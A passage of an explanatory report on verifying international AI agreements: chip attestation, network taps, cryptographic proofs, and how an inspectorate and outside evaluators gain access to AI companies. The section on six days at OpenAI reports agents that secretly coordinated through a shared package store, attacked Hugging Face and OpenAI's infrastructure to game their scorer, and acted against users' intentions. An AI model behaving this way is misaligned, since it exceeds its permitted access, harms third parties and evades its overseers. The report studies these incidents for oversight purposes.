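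No arms control treaty is known to have used these methods on real warheads with inspectors from states without nuclear weapons. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, Glaser explained that past negotiations had dealt with long-range missiles, submarines and bombers but not with verifying warheads, partly because that might expose secrets. South Africa, the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them all up, dismantled its six bombs before telling the IAEA that they had existed. Inspectors later had to reconstruct what had happened from records, leftover material and interviews.

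## Black-box tools for checking AI data centres

The British-Norwegian information barrier had to answer one question about a stationary object. But an AI data centre may hold tens of thousands of chips, which can run a model for customers in the morning and train a new one in the afternoon. A black-box tool there has to establish what the chips computed and show inspectors only whether it broke a rule.

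No black-box tool for checking AI data centres is ready for use between rival states. The designs differ in how close they are to working and in what a state would have to learn before it could trust the results.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys the options, drawing on published work and 18 interviews with experts. It covers only computing that occupies thousands of chips for several months, and divides verification into four tasks. For declared work, inspectors must confirm that a model came from the training run the developer describes, and that the model, data and code have the properties the rule requires. They must also account for all the computing in known data centres and make sure that there are no hidden ones.

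The survey describes six "layers" of verification. Each could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a treaty that used several would not depend on any one of them.

| Layer | How it works | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip logs traces of its activity for confidential analysis | Clearest view of what chips do | States may not trust the supplier, and may have to replace insecure chips |
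| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips | Can work with existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chip |
| Analog sensors | Meters estimate total computing, and secured chips re-run declared work to see whether it explains the total | Can work with existing chips | Probably needs a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a confidential channel | Simple and nearly ready | Depends on how many people are in on a violation, and how loyal they are |
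| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | States gather their own information | A state can do it alone | Other states can't easily check the findings |

The layers that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to evade the technical layers until researchers have solved a long list of problems. But to catch an engineer in an inconsistency, an interviewer has to know how training runs normally go, which is the expertise that black-box tools are supposed to make unnecessary.

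### Attestation by the chip

Attestation means that a chip produces a signed statement about what it is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats Nvidia's H100 as the most relevant existing example. In outline, the process has four steps:

1. The manufacturer fuses secret keys into the chip.
2. When the chip starts up, it accepts its basic software only if the software carries a valid signature.
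3. The developer's program and data go into a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the owner of the machine is not supposed to be able to read.
4. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs a report containing the hash. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program both sides have approved.

A black-box tool takes in the developer's code, data and weights and outputs a short signed claim, so the verifier never sees the code or the data. The claim might be that a run stayed below a limit on computing, that the developer did not use a prohibited dataset, or that a safety test gave a particular result.

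The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the research group behind Harack and colleagues' report, thinks attestation is already possible on a limited scale for computations of low sensitivity, using recent Nvidia chips, but that extremely sensitive computations will require serious investment in data centre security. Chipmakers developed attestation features for cloud computing, to protect customers from other customers and from the company that owns the machines. Under a treaty, the owner is the party suspected of cheating, and it has the chips for years.

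*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates treaty-grade attestation as "requires R&D", the second-lowest of its four grades, for ideas that are plausible but lack a working prototype. It also reports that the protected environments on AI chips do not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, which include every frontier training run. This comes from a 2025 paper, which mentioned that Nvidia had suggested adding support for such jobs in its next generation, so newer chips may have it. *Hardware-Level Governance* also cites an estimate that on-chip metering, a related tool that counts a chip's operations, would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that enough of the new chips would come into use after another four years. Even if chip companies started now, that would take until the early 2030s.

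### Recording a cluster's traffic

Cankaya and colleagues propose a Secure Gateway Device, which sits where the data centre's network meets the outside world. It does not rely on the AI chips' own security.

The answer leaves the data centre through the gateway, which computes a hash of it and sends only the hash to the verifier. The developer stores the full text, along with a record of which questions and answers went into which hash. Months later, the verifier picks that hash and asks the developer to account for it. The developer sends the original question and answer to a sealed facility, where computers repeat the work and hash the result. If the new hash matches the old one, the answer came from the declared work. The verifier's staff see only whether the hashes match, not the text.

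Both sides had to trust the same electronics in the warhead barrier. Cankaya and colleagues avoid this problem by letting each side watch the other's equipment. On the line that carries hashes to the verifier, a passive splitter divides the light in the optical fibre and gives the developer a copy of the signal, so the developer can confirm that nothing except hashes is leaving. The splitter has no processor, so it runs no software that anyone could rig.

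Some routine fields in network traffic need random numbers, which neither side should be able to choose. Each side therefore commits to a string of 0s and 1s before seeing the other's. The device then combines the two strings, writing 0 where the digits match and 1 where they differ. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its string at random.

The two sides also have to agree how much traffic goes into each hash. A single hash for a whole month would take almost no storage, but checking it would mean repeating a month of work. The least efficient arrangement is a separate hash for every token. Cankaya and colleagues estimate its storage needs for a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips serving a model to the public. In a year the verifier would collect about 200 petabytes of hashes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and the developer would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes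 of text. The developer's hard drives would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Grouping more tokens into each hash could reduce the storage by several orders of magnitude.

Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues ran a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,600 times as much. They argue that the parts exist, since Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, already monitors trades with dozens of fast programmable network taps. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. It could use one server to run a model, one gateway and one server for the checks.

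The estimates also concern only traffic between a finished model and its users, which leaves a gap for a treaty on training. During a training run, chips exchange enormous amounts of data inside the building, and a gateway at the entrance records none of it. Cankaya and colleagues are also working on taps for this internal traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives a related design its "requires R&D" rating. In that design, a separate processor shares a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and monitors everything that goes in and out.

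### Cryptographic proofs of training

Many researchers use the term "proof of training" for the kind of record that Shavit's inspectors would check by replaying the training. This is confusing because a cryptographic proof in the strict sense lets someone verify a computation without repeating it or seeing the data.

This sounds impossible, but a simpler method from the 1970s, due to the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, shows how part of it can work. Training consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where

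*A* = [1 2; 3 4], *B* = [5 6; 7 8] and *C* = [19 22; 43 50]

with a semicolon marking the start of a new row. Instead of repeating the multiplication, the verifier picks a random column of 0s and 1s, for example *r* = (1, 1). It multiplies *B* by *r* to get (11, 15), and *A* by that to get (41, 93). It then multiplies *C* by *r*, which also gives (41, 93), so the claim passes. If the developer had written 51 instead of 50, the last step would have given (41, 94) and exposed the error.

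With *r* = (1, 0) the verifier would have missed the error, but each random choice has at least a 50% chance of catching a false result. Twenty checks would miss a false result less than once in a million times. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, twenty checks take about 170 times less arithmetic than the full multiplication, and the verifier can do them without knowing what the numbers are for.

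A zero-knowledge proof hides the numbers that the verifier would see in Freivalds' method. The developer first commits to its weights and data in a form it cannot change later, then answers random checks on the hidden values. The verifier receives the claim and a compact proof, which it can check on its own computer. The data can stay on the developer's premises, so nobody needs a sealed facility.

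The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce a proof. Shavit judged zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for large training runs, so he proposed a neutral cluster for replay. In 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated proofs of training, including those based on replay, as "requires R&D", and listed them among its four priorities for investment. A proof that a developer carried out the declared run correctly also doesn't show that its other chips were idle, so a treaty would need taps or meters too.

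Negotiators shouldn't count on any one of these designs. Of the eight verification proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU*, four include both on-chip and off-chip tools. Three of those four, and one other, include cryptographic proofs of training. The paper leaves open whether off-chip tools could cover every chip that lacks built-in security.

### What a state must know to trust the tool

A state that did not build a tool has to authenticate it or rely on someone else who has. The table shows what authentication would involve for each design, and whether the same knowledge would help the state train a model. The judgements in the last column are untested inferences from how the designs work.

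| Tool | What an authenticator has to understand | Help with training a model |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Chip design, manufacturing, basic software, cryptography | Very little, though it might help with designing chips |
| Traffic recording | Networks, optical fibre, programmable hardware, hashes | Almost none |
| Sealed replay facility | Physical security, computer hardware, the replay program | Little, until someone has to explain a mismatch |
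| Power meters combined with replay | Electrical measurement, and how efficiently training uses chips | Some |
| Cryptographic proofs | Mathematics, and how software turns a training step into equations | Little beyond what textbooks teach |

Most of this expertise comes from banking, telecommunications and hardware security. A country with no AI company may have many people who can test a network tap. They could practise on Cankaya and colleagues' three-machine demonstration, using a freely downloadable model. Installing the equipment would reveal little by itself. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. A technician in a data centre is more likely to pick up useful knowledge from the engineers who work there.

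Attestation could teach inspectors about advanced chips, a risk that the other designs mostly avoid. Baker and colleagues say that nobody has yet solved how to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches its published design. Anyone who authenticated a whole AI chip this way would study one of the most advanced products in the industry, and chips are what a newcomer lacks most. Even with the design, a newcomer would struggle to get working chips, because very few factories could make them. Engineers can also reduce what the authenticator has to see by putting the security functions in a small, separate part of the chip with a public design. In one proposal for metering, each security block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, whereas an H100 has 80 billion. The authenticator would still have to confirm how the blocks connect to the rest of the chip.

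Inspectors need some knowledge of training to interpret power meters, even though these look like the least revealing tool. Suppose they monitor 50,000 chips for 90 days, or 108 million chip-hours. If they can estimate the chips' work only to within 10%, the uncertainty is almost 11 million chip-hours, which is more than the roughly 6 million used to train the larger Apertus model. To narrow that margin, inspectors need to know how heavily a well-run training job uses its chips and how this affects power use. Baker and colleagues count this among the open problems. The knowledge would be of some use to a newcomer, since the Apertus team got only about half the speed from each chip that Epoch AI assumes for xAI, but achieving a better speed is much harder than knowing it is possible.

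Black-box tools could do most at the replay facility to keep training skills from spreading. In Shavit's scheme, honest replays never match exactly, so experts have to set a tolerance and investigate replays that fall outside it. If computers could repeat the work exactly, comparing two hashes would be enough. Cankaya and colleagues report that exact repetition is already possible when a finished model answers questions, provided the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published software that makes exact repetition possible for one of its large models, apparently with little loss of speed. A frontier training run would be harder to repeat exactly, and faulty hardware would still cause some mismatches. But with fewer mismatches, there would be fewer reasons to let an analyst read the training code.

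### Who chooses the question

A black-box tool checks only what its designers built it to check. Baker and colleagues note that even if inspectors could verify perfectly that a model took fewer than X operations to train, or scored below Y on a test of dangerous abilities, someone would still have to work out whether those rules make anyone safer. Under a limit of 10^25 operations, for example, a perfect tool would have reported that Kimi K2.5 complied, even though it scored about the same as Grok 4.

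Negotiators need to know enough about training to decide what a black-box tool should check, including which inputs make a model more capable and how quickly this changes. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives two reasons why a limit on training compute will not work forever. More efficient algorithms can let a run that obeys the limit produce a model the limit was supposed to prevent. Developers can also make a finished model more capable without a new training run by giving it more computing power when it answers. A state that cannot judge such changes has to take someone else's word that a passing result from the tool is still meaningful.

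Much of the evidence relevant to a limit on computing power is public, such as Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. A small group of university researchers could advise a government on these estimates without inspecting anyone's training run. The experts who choose the question can therefore be few and can work from published material, much as Norwegian scientists helped to specify the warhead barrier before anyone put a warhead in front of it.

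Rules about training methods are more dangerous because they can reveal which methods work. If a treaty banned a particular way of building reinforcement-learning environments, every government would learn from the ban that the method works. Seeing the Soviet pulsed reactor was enough to convince P. K. Iyengar that the idea was worth pursuing, and a precise ban could be enough to convince an able AI team. Negotiators who want to avoid this should prefer rules about quantities or test results, even though such rules are cruder. They should also limit how often inspectors can change the question a tool answers. A tool that answered any question would eventually reveal the secrets it was supposed to protect, as would an information barrier with an adjustable threshold.

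Experts also can't determine how much uncertainty is acceptable. Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were based on how much doubt each government would tolerate, not on seismology. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, which would have needed inspections. Daley argues that a zero-knowledge proof can limit what an inspector learns, but governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

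### What permitted data could reveal

Daley worries most that harmless-looking answers become more revealing as analysis improves. A series of attestations could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing is. An observer could combine these with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers. The inspected state must also consider what future AI systems might infer from data the inspectors have stored. So it restricts access, which leaves the other side less certain and prompts it to ask for more. Better monitoring tools could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

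Daley's partial remedy is "filterability". The inspected state should be able to check what the tool collected, what the inspectors kept and whom they told. Before anyone relies on a tool, independent testers should also measure how much it reveals when inspectors use it repeatedly and combine the results with other sources. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced such leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but says this work doesn't establish that the approach would succeed against a determined state.

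Cankaya and colleagues' gateway meets part of this standard, because the developer receives a copy of everything the verifier receives. They recommend hashing at least ten tokens together, since the verifier might otherwise work out very short texts by trial and error. But the hashes arrive with timestamps, so the verifier would still learn when the data centre was busy.

Hardly anything on Daley's list would help a newcomer train a model, though nearly all of it would help a rival with its planning. A state with no frontier laboratory gains little from knowing how often OpenAI runs experiments. The effect on newcomers is indirect. If rivals reject automatic monitoring because they fear what others could infer from it, they may fall back on in-person inspectors, who could learn more about training than the tools would have revealed.

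### Secret weaknesses and hidden flaws

To authenticate a tool, experts have to look for its weaknesses, and a list of them would help anyone who wants to cheat. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that research on verification "could serve as a guide for evaders". Daley would publish some of the tests and leave the rest to a panel whose members have security clearances or are trusted by both sides. The panel would keep its methods secret but release its conclusions and say how uncertain they were. This would protect the tool, but most member states would have to trust a few experts, as they did with the weapon designs found in Libya.

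Black-box tools would reduce what inspectors learn about training, but some of the people who check the tools would learn a good deal about security. An expert who knows how a data centre detects tampering is better able to help someone break in and steal a model's weights, and a state that stole the weights would not need to learn how to train a model. A treaty can limit this danger by making the tools' general designs public, so that their security does not depend on secrecy, and by restricting knowledge of how each site has installed them. Fewer people need to know the site details, and the inspectorate can change some of those details when staff leave.

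Joint development raises the opposite problem, because a partner might secretly build in a flaw. Bucknall and colleagues suggest open development and paying people to find faults, but these may not be enough for the most advanced chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to check chip design and manufacture that found no single technique gives sufficient assurance against a highly capable adversary.

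The proposed solution is to share the specification but not the hardware. Each side supplies the processors it relies on and watches the other's output through the splitters, so a flaw in one side's processor should show up on the other side's copy. States that cannot make their own processors could buy ordinary programmable ones, which are harder to rig in advance because the maker does not know what circuit the buyer will load. That makes traffic recording the most promising of these designs for a treaty with many members, though nobody has built the device.

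### Preparing the tools before a treaty

Governments would have to start this work well before they need it. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker, who later led the six-layer survey, compared AI with three types of nuclear agreement. He concluded that the foreseeable problems of verifying AI rules could become no harder than those nuclear negotiators had managed, but only with preparation. That meant developing secure, affordable ways to check hardware while protecting the owner's privacy, and setting up an incomplete verification system early so that governments could fill the gaps quickly once they had the political will.

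States can develop monitoring methods before they agree on a treaty, as they did for nuclear testing. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and trying out methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks two decades is too long for AI and suggests short rounds of testing, which might begin as separate national exercises.

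The United States and China have only begun to talk about AI. Their new dialogue and incident channel include no means of verification, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out. The American think tank IFP has recommended using the dialogue to prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to build technical capacity for verification together, which would involve other states.

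On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose twelve authors include Chinese and Western scholars. The paper draws lessons from past cooperation, then examines how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. It divides the ways of checking them into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which it treats as complementary. Inspections and interviews fit most naturally under oversight, zero-knowledge proofs under proof, and network taps under infrastructure. Attestation falls between proof and infrastructure, because the chip both produces the evidence and forms part of the data centre.

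Shih and colleagues discuss how the United States and China could pursue "mutually trusted R&D" on verification. They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding practical arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing, and the involvement of public authorities and industry. Their paper concerns two countries that already know how to train frontier models. If these two develop the tools alone, other treaty members may doubt the green light, as Norwegian reviewers expected states without nuclear weapons to doubt a barrier designed by states that had them. Engineers from the other treaty members could help specify and test the network taps from the start, since that work requires no access to a frontier training run.

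## An AI inspectorate: whose experts enter and what member states see

Even with good tools, some work would remain for people inside AI companies, such as finding out why a replay failed. In the closest existing practice to a treaty inspection, companies invite outside evaluators to test their models and, in a few cases in 2026, to study their internal records.

### What outside evaluators saw in 2026

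Most evaluators see what a model does but not how the company made it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, rank three levels of access, from testing a model's behaviour to reading the company's documents to examining the model's internals. They judge that under the voluntary agreements of 2024 and 2025, the main outside evaluators (the UK government's AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI) could routinely get only behavioural access. Behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they can't prove that it has no hidden aim, because a model that hides an aim during the test leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

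Such tests can still produce useful findings, such as the UK institute's estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities. A state that sent inspectors on these terms would learn how to test models but very little about how to train them.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, had deeper access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let its researchers study their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. Each company approved which non-public evidence could appear in the report, but METR kept editorial control. The report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident,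 METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The terms varied a good deal over the year.

| Work | What METR saw | Company's control over publication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk report on four companies, February–March | Internal models, raw reasoning, some non-public information | Approved non-public evidence | Public report |
| Investigation at OpenAI, July–August | Transcripts and messages from one incident | Could redact non-public information | 91-page report |
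| Assessment at Anthropic, August–October | Internal data on training and research, staff interviews | Could redact non-public information | Conclusions, without most of the best evidence |
| Review of part of Anthropic's risk report, October | Only the company's internal report | Could veto the review | Published without redactions |

According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for this work, although companies give it access to models and let it use them for free.

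### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym to test tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and data. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the scorer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

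OpenAI let in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits. The visit was meant to last two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They could read the agents' logs only in the company's San Francisco offices, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted.

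The researchers first worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. When they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from agents that had used the main message board. To check the larger set, the researchers picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Treaty inspectors could check one set of records against another in the same way without knowing how to train a model. The check would miss anything the host had removed from both sets.

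Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged three million, one person would need about a century of full-time work to read them. The researchers therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credits for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The reading agents missed data, made up differences between datasets and often accepted the rogue agents' view of their own actions. METR found no sign that the reading agents had lied, but could not rule it out.

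A treaty inspectorate would also need AI to read records on this scale. It should not let the host supply the model, because a host that wanted to hide something could train the model to overlook it. The inspectorate could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines, though that model might be less capable than the host's.

OpenAI also decided which questions the researchers could answer. They could study what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not how training had led to this behaviour or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained and used the main model. It limited the public report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100.

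Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told the newspaper that the investigation had arguably missed the most important part of the incident, when agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee now at the AI Now Institute, said that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also care about intellectual property. METR had itself argued in July that investigators should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder.

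Finding out how training produced the behaviour would have taught the researchers more about OpenAI's methods than any other part of the investigation, and it could also have embarrassed the company most. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI excluded this question to protect its methods or to avoid embarrassment, so a treaty should specify the grounds on which a host may refuse a question and have someone other than the host judge whether they apply.

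METR also admitted that it knew, while drafting and editing, that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stood by its conclusions. Treaty inspectors with a right of entry would have less reason to worry about this.

### Conclusions without the evidence

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company showed it data on several stages of training, the computing power used in each area, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

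Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that publishing the causes of Anthropic's speed-up risked giving others a "roadmap" to go faster. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

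This arrangement is close to letting only the secretariat see the data, with the public in the place of the member states. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. But it had secured the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. A treaty secretariat could attach the same kind of statement to each of its conclusions, so that members would at least know how much they were taking on trust.

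METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Readers could see the disagreement, but they could not examine all the evidence to decide who was right.

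### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and the company committed to letting third-party evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic later described the access in a post, "An update on independent evaluators".

METR's autumn publications do not test these pledges. McCandlish wrote that the work on acceleration had begun well before the embedded evaluators and was separate from them. The October review of another part of Anthropic's risk report also came from an older arrangement. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they did not have the access described in Anthropic's post and expect different terms in future.

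On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor and a board committee that oversees the results. National Law Review points out that the accord is voluntary and does not set qualifications for auditors, define their independence or require anyone to publish their reports. A company can choose and pay its own auditor. Other governments would have no right to see the results.

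Embedded evaluators and auditors could later serve as inspectors, since they will already know what a company's records look like and where the gaps are. But they will mostly come from countries that already have frontier laboratories, and their contracts may stop them from using what they learned.

### From compute declarations to a desk in the office

Proposals for treaty inspections differ widely in what inspectors would see. The last column below is the author's inference.

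| What inspectors see | A question they could answer | What they would learn about training |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations of chips and computing power | Does the declared run stay below the limit? | Almost nothing |
| A finished model's answers | Can it help with a cyberattack? | How to test models |
| Copies of the model saved during training | When did a dangerous ability appear? | How abilities develop during a run |
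| Training data, reinforcement-learning environments and settings | Did the developer use forbidden data? | Unpublished methods |
| A log of problems and the developer's responses | Did the developer train away a warning sign? | How experienced engineers make decisions |
| Code, messages and work logs, with a desk on site | Is anyone doing forbidden research? | Much of what a new employee would learn |

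The three levels, from saved copies to the problem log, come from Apollo Research, which wants third parties to examine training runs for signs that a model is secretly pursuing aims of its own. Apollo distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that fit in a sentence or two, such as an algorithmic detail. Inspectors can work with bulk data on the developer's machines, with limits on how much they can copy out. Limits on copying don't protect the short secrets, because inspectors can remember them.

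Apollo thinks developers could share the problem log much more easily than the training data. That may be true for keeping secrets from a competitor, but a newcomer could learn more from the log than from the data. A frontier laboratory's log would contain many lessons like the one about learning rates that the Apertus team could have used, along with what the engineers tried and whether it worked. Inspectors from states without a frontier laboratory should therefore not see the log, even if the developer doesn't mind.

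One of Apollo's suggestions would reveal much less. The evaluator writes instructions for an AI grader, and the developer runs the grader over the training data and returns only the scores. This could answer a narrow question, such as how many documents contain code for breaking into computers. Apollo warns that evaluators would almost certainly need to see some of the raw data to write good instructions.

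The most intrusive proposal comes from some people who favour a slowdown. They want American and Chinese inspectors to have read-only access to laboratories in each other's countries. The inspectors would see messages, work logs, code and computing records, and could question staff at their desks. Supporters say this needs no new technology and would reveal little that the two countries could not learn anyway from staff changing jobs, published research and spying.

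*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, makes a similar argument for more public disclosure. They think most or all frontier companies in the United States and China already understand the industry's general technical measures, so publishing them would not change the balance between the two countries. They make an exception for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about.

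Both arguments concern countries that already have frontier laboratories, and neither would justify giving the same access to inspectors from 30 other states.

A treaty could let the two leading powers inspect each other in depth and give the other members the results from black-box tools. American inspectors would have a strong reason to report Chinese cheating, and Chinese inspectors would have a strong reason to report American cheating. This arrangement would spread little capability, but it would not protect the other members if the two powers agreed to ignore each other's violations. Those members would still need evidence from people who worked for neither government.

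### What a secretariat can and cannot protect

A secretariat could provide the experts, and restricting inspection data to its staff would limit how many people learned from it. If 30 states each sent two analysts to examine a company's code, 60 people would see it, whereas a secretariat might need only ten.

The disadvantage is greatest for members with the least expertise. A government with its own specialists can at least judge whether a conclusion is plausible and ask sensible questions about it, while a government without them can only accept or reject it, and may simply follow an ally.

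The secretariat's staff would also be a target. METR (2026) described two attacks on its systems that year. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models through a researcher's unprotected web application and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. In May, METR came under sustained attack from people who seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. Around the same time, a fault in one of its public services exposed a database that mistakenly contained sensitive model data. METR believes the attackers never obtained that data.

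A treaty secretariat would hold secrets from several companies and countries, which would make it a target for well-equipped national intelligence services. It could limit the damage from a theft by keeping as little as possible. OpenAI let investigators read logs only in its offices, so nobody could steal those logs from METR. But under this arrangement the host keeps the evidence and could later change it. Inspectors could detect changes by taking away a hash of every file they read.

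Recruitment would be difficult too. All four evaluators that Seth and Sankarapu name are based in Britain or the United States. Most people who understand frontier training runs learned about them by working for the companies a treaty would inspect, and they may still own shares in those companies or hope to return. An inspectorate could require recruits to sell their shares and bar them from inspecting their former employers, but with so few companies to inspect, that would leave some of them with little to do.

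### Rules for the staff

Rules on inspectors' nationality can reduce the risk of spreading AI capability while increasing the risk of espionage, or the reverse. Analysts from countries with a frontier laboratory would learn the least from reading another laboratory's code, but they may be spying for a rival. Analysts from a country with no such laboratory could learn far more, though their country is less able to use the secrets to compete. The IAEA left bomb designs to specialists from the nuclear-weapon states, but in AI the equivalent specialists would often come from the inspected company's main rival.

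Code review could therefore go to a small permanent group of analysts from several countries that already have the skill, with each case reviewed by a pair from rival states. Other members would not see the code, but they could choose which cases the pairs examined and confirm that both analysts had signed the result. The inspected state should be able to object to an individual, but not to every candidate from a particular country, because otherwise it could exclude the whole group.

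Longer contracts would mean fewer analysts take the knowledge home. If 20 analysts had access to code, about seven would leave each year on three-year contracts and two on ten-year contracts. But analysts who stay for ten years lose touch with current methods unless they keep practising.

A cooling-off period would stop former analysts from working on AI training for some time after they leave. The earlier formula for the worth of unpublished methods still applies, with the wait subtracted from the state's lag. If *g* is the yearly improvement in methods, *u* the unpublished share and *t* the lag in months, an analyst who waits *c* months brings home an advantage of

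*g*^(*u*(*t* − *c*)/12)

for as long as *c* is less than *t*. This assumes that the state keeps advancing at the leaders' pace. For a state 12 months behind, with *g* = 6 and half of the progress unpublished, the advantage falls from 2.4 times the computing power with no wait to 1.6 after six months, and disappears after a year. With *g* = 60, it falls from 7.7 to 2.8 after six months.

A waiting period would do less to reduce the value of general engineering skill, or of the secrets if the treaty had stopped frontier training. The inspectorate would also have to pay people while they waited, and it could not stop them from talking privately to their governments.

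Members also need a way to challenge a finding without seeing the data behind it. They could ask for a second team to repeat the work, or they could choose more segments of a training run for replay. The treaty should limit the number of challenges so that no state can use them to extract secrets.

Another option, suggested by the author, is to test the analysts themselves. A member state could send the secretariat training records from small public models, some genuine and some forged, without revealing which were which. If the analysts caught all of 20 forgeries, the state could be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than 14% of similar ones. To lower that figure to 5%, they would have to catch all of 59. They would also have to identify the genuine records correctly, since an analyst who called everything forged would catch every forgery. A perfect score would be encouraging but not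 conclusive, because forgeries in a frontier run could be much harder to spot.

### Middle powers as verifiers

The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026, argues that Australia should lead on verification because it has no frontier laboratory to protect or improve. A country that has one might go easy on its own companies or use inspections to spy on rivals.

Australia has relevant experience. In 1996 it took the stalled draft of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to the UN General Assembly, and it now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country. It also has a nuclear safeguards office and an AI Safety Institute, announced in December 2025, though neither is responsible for verifying AI agreements. The Lowy article proposes that the two plan a research programme, which could use some of the country's 160 data centres to test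 methods such as telling AI training from other computing by its pattern of electricity use.

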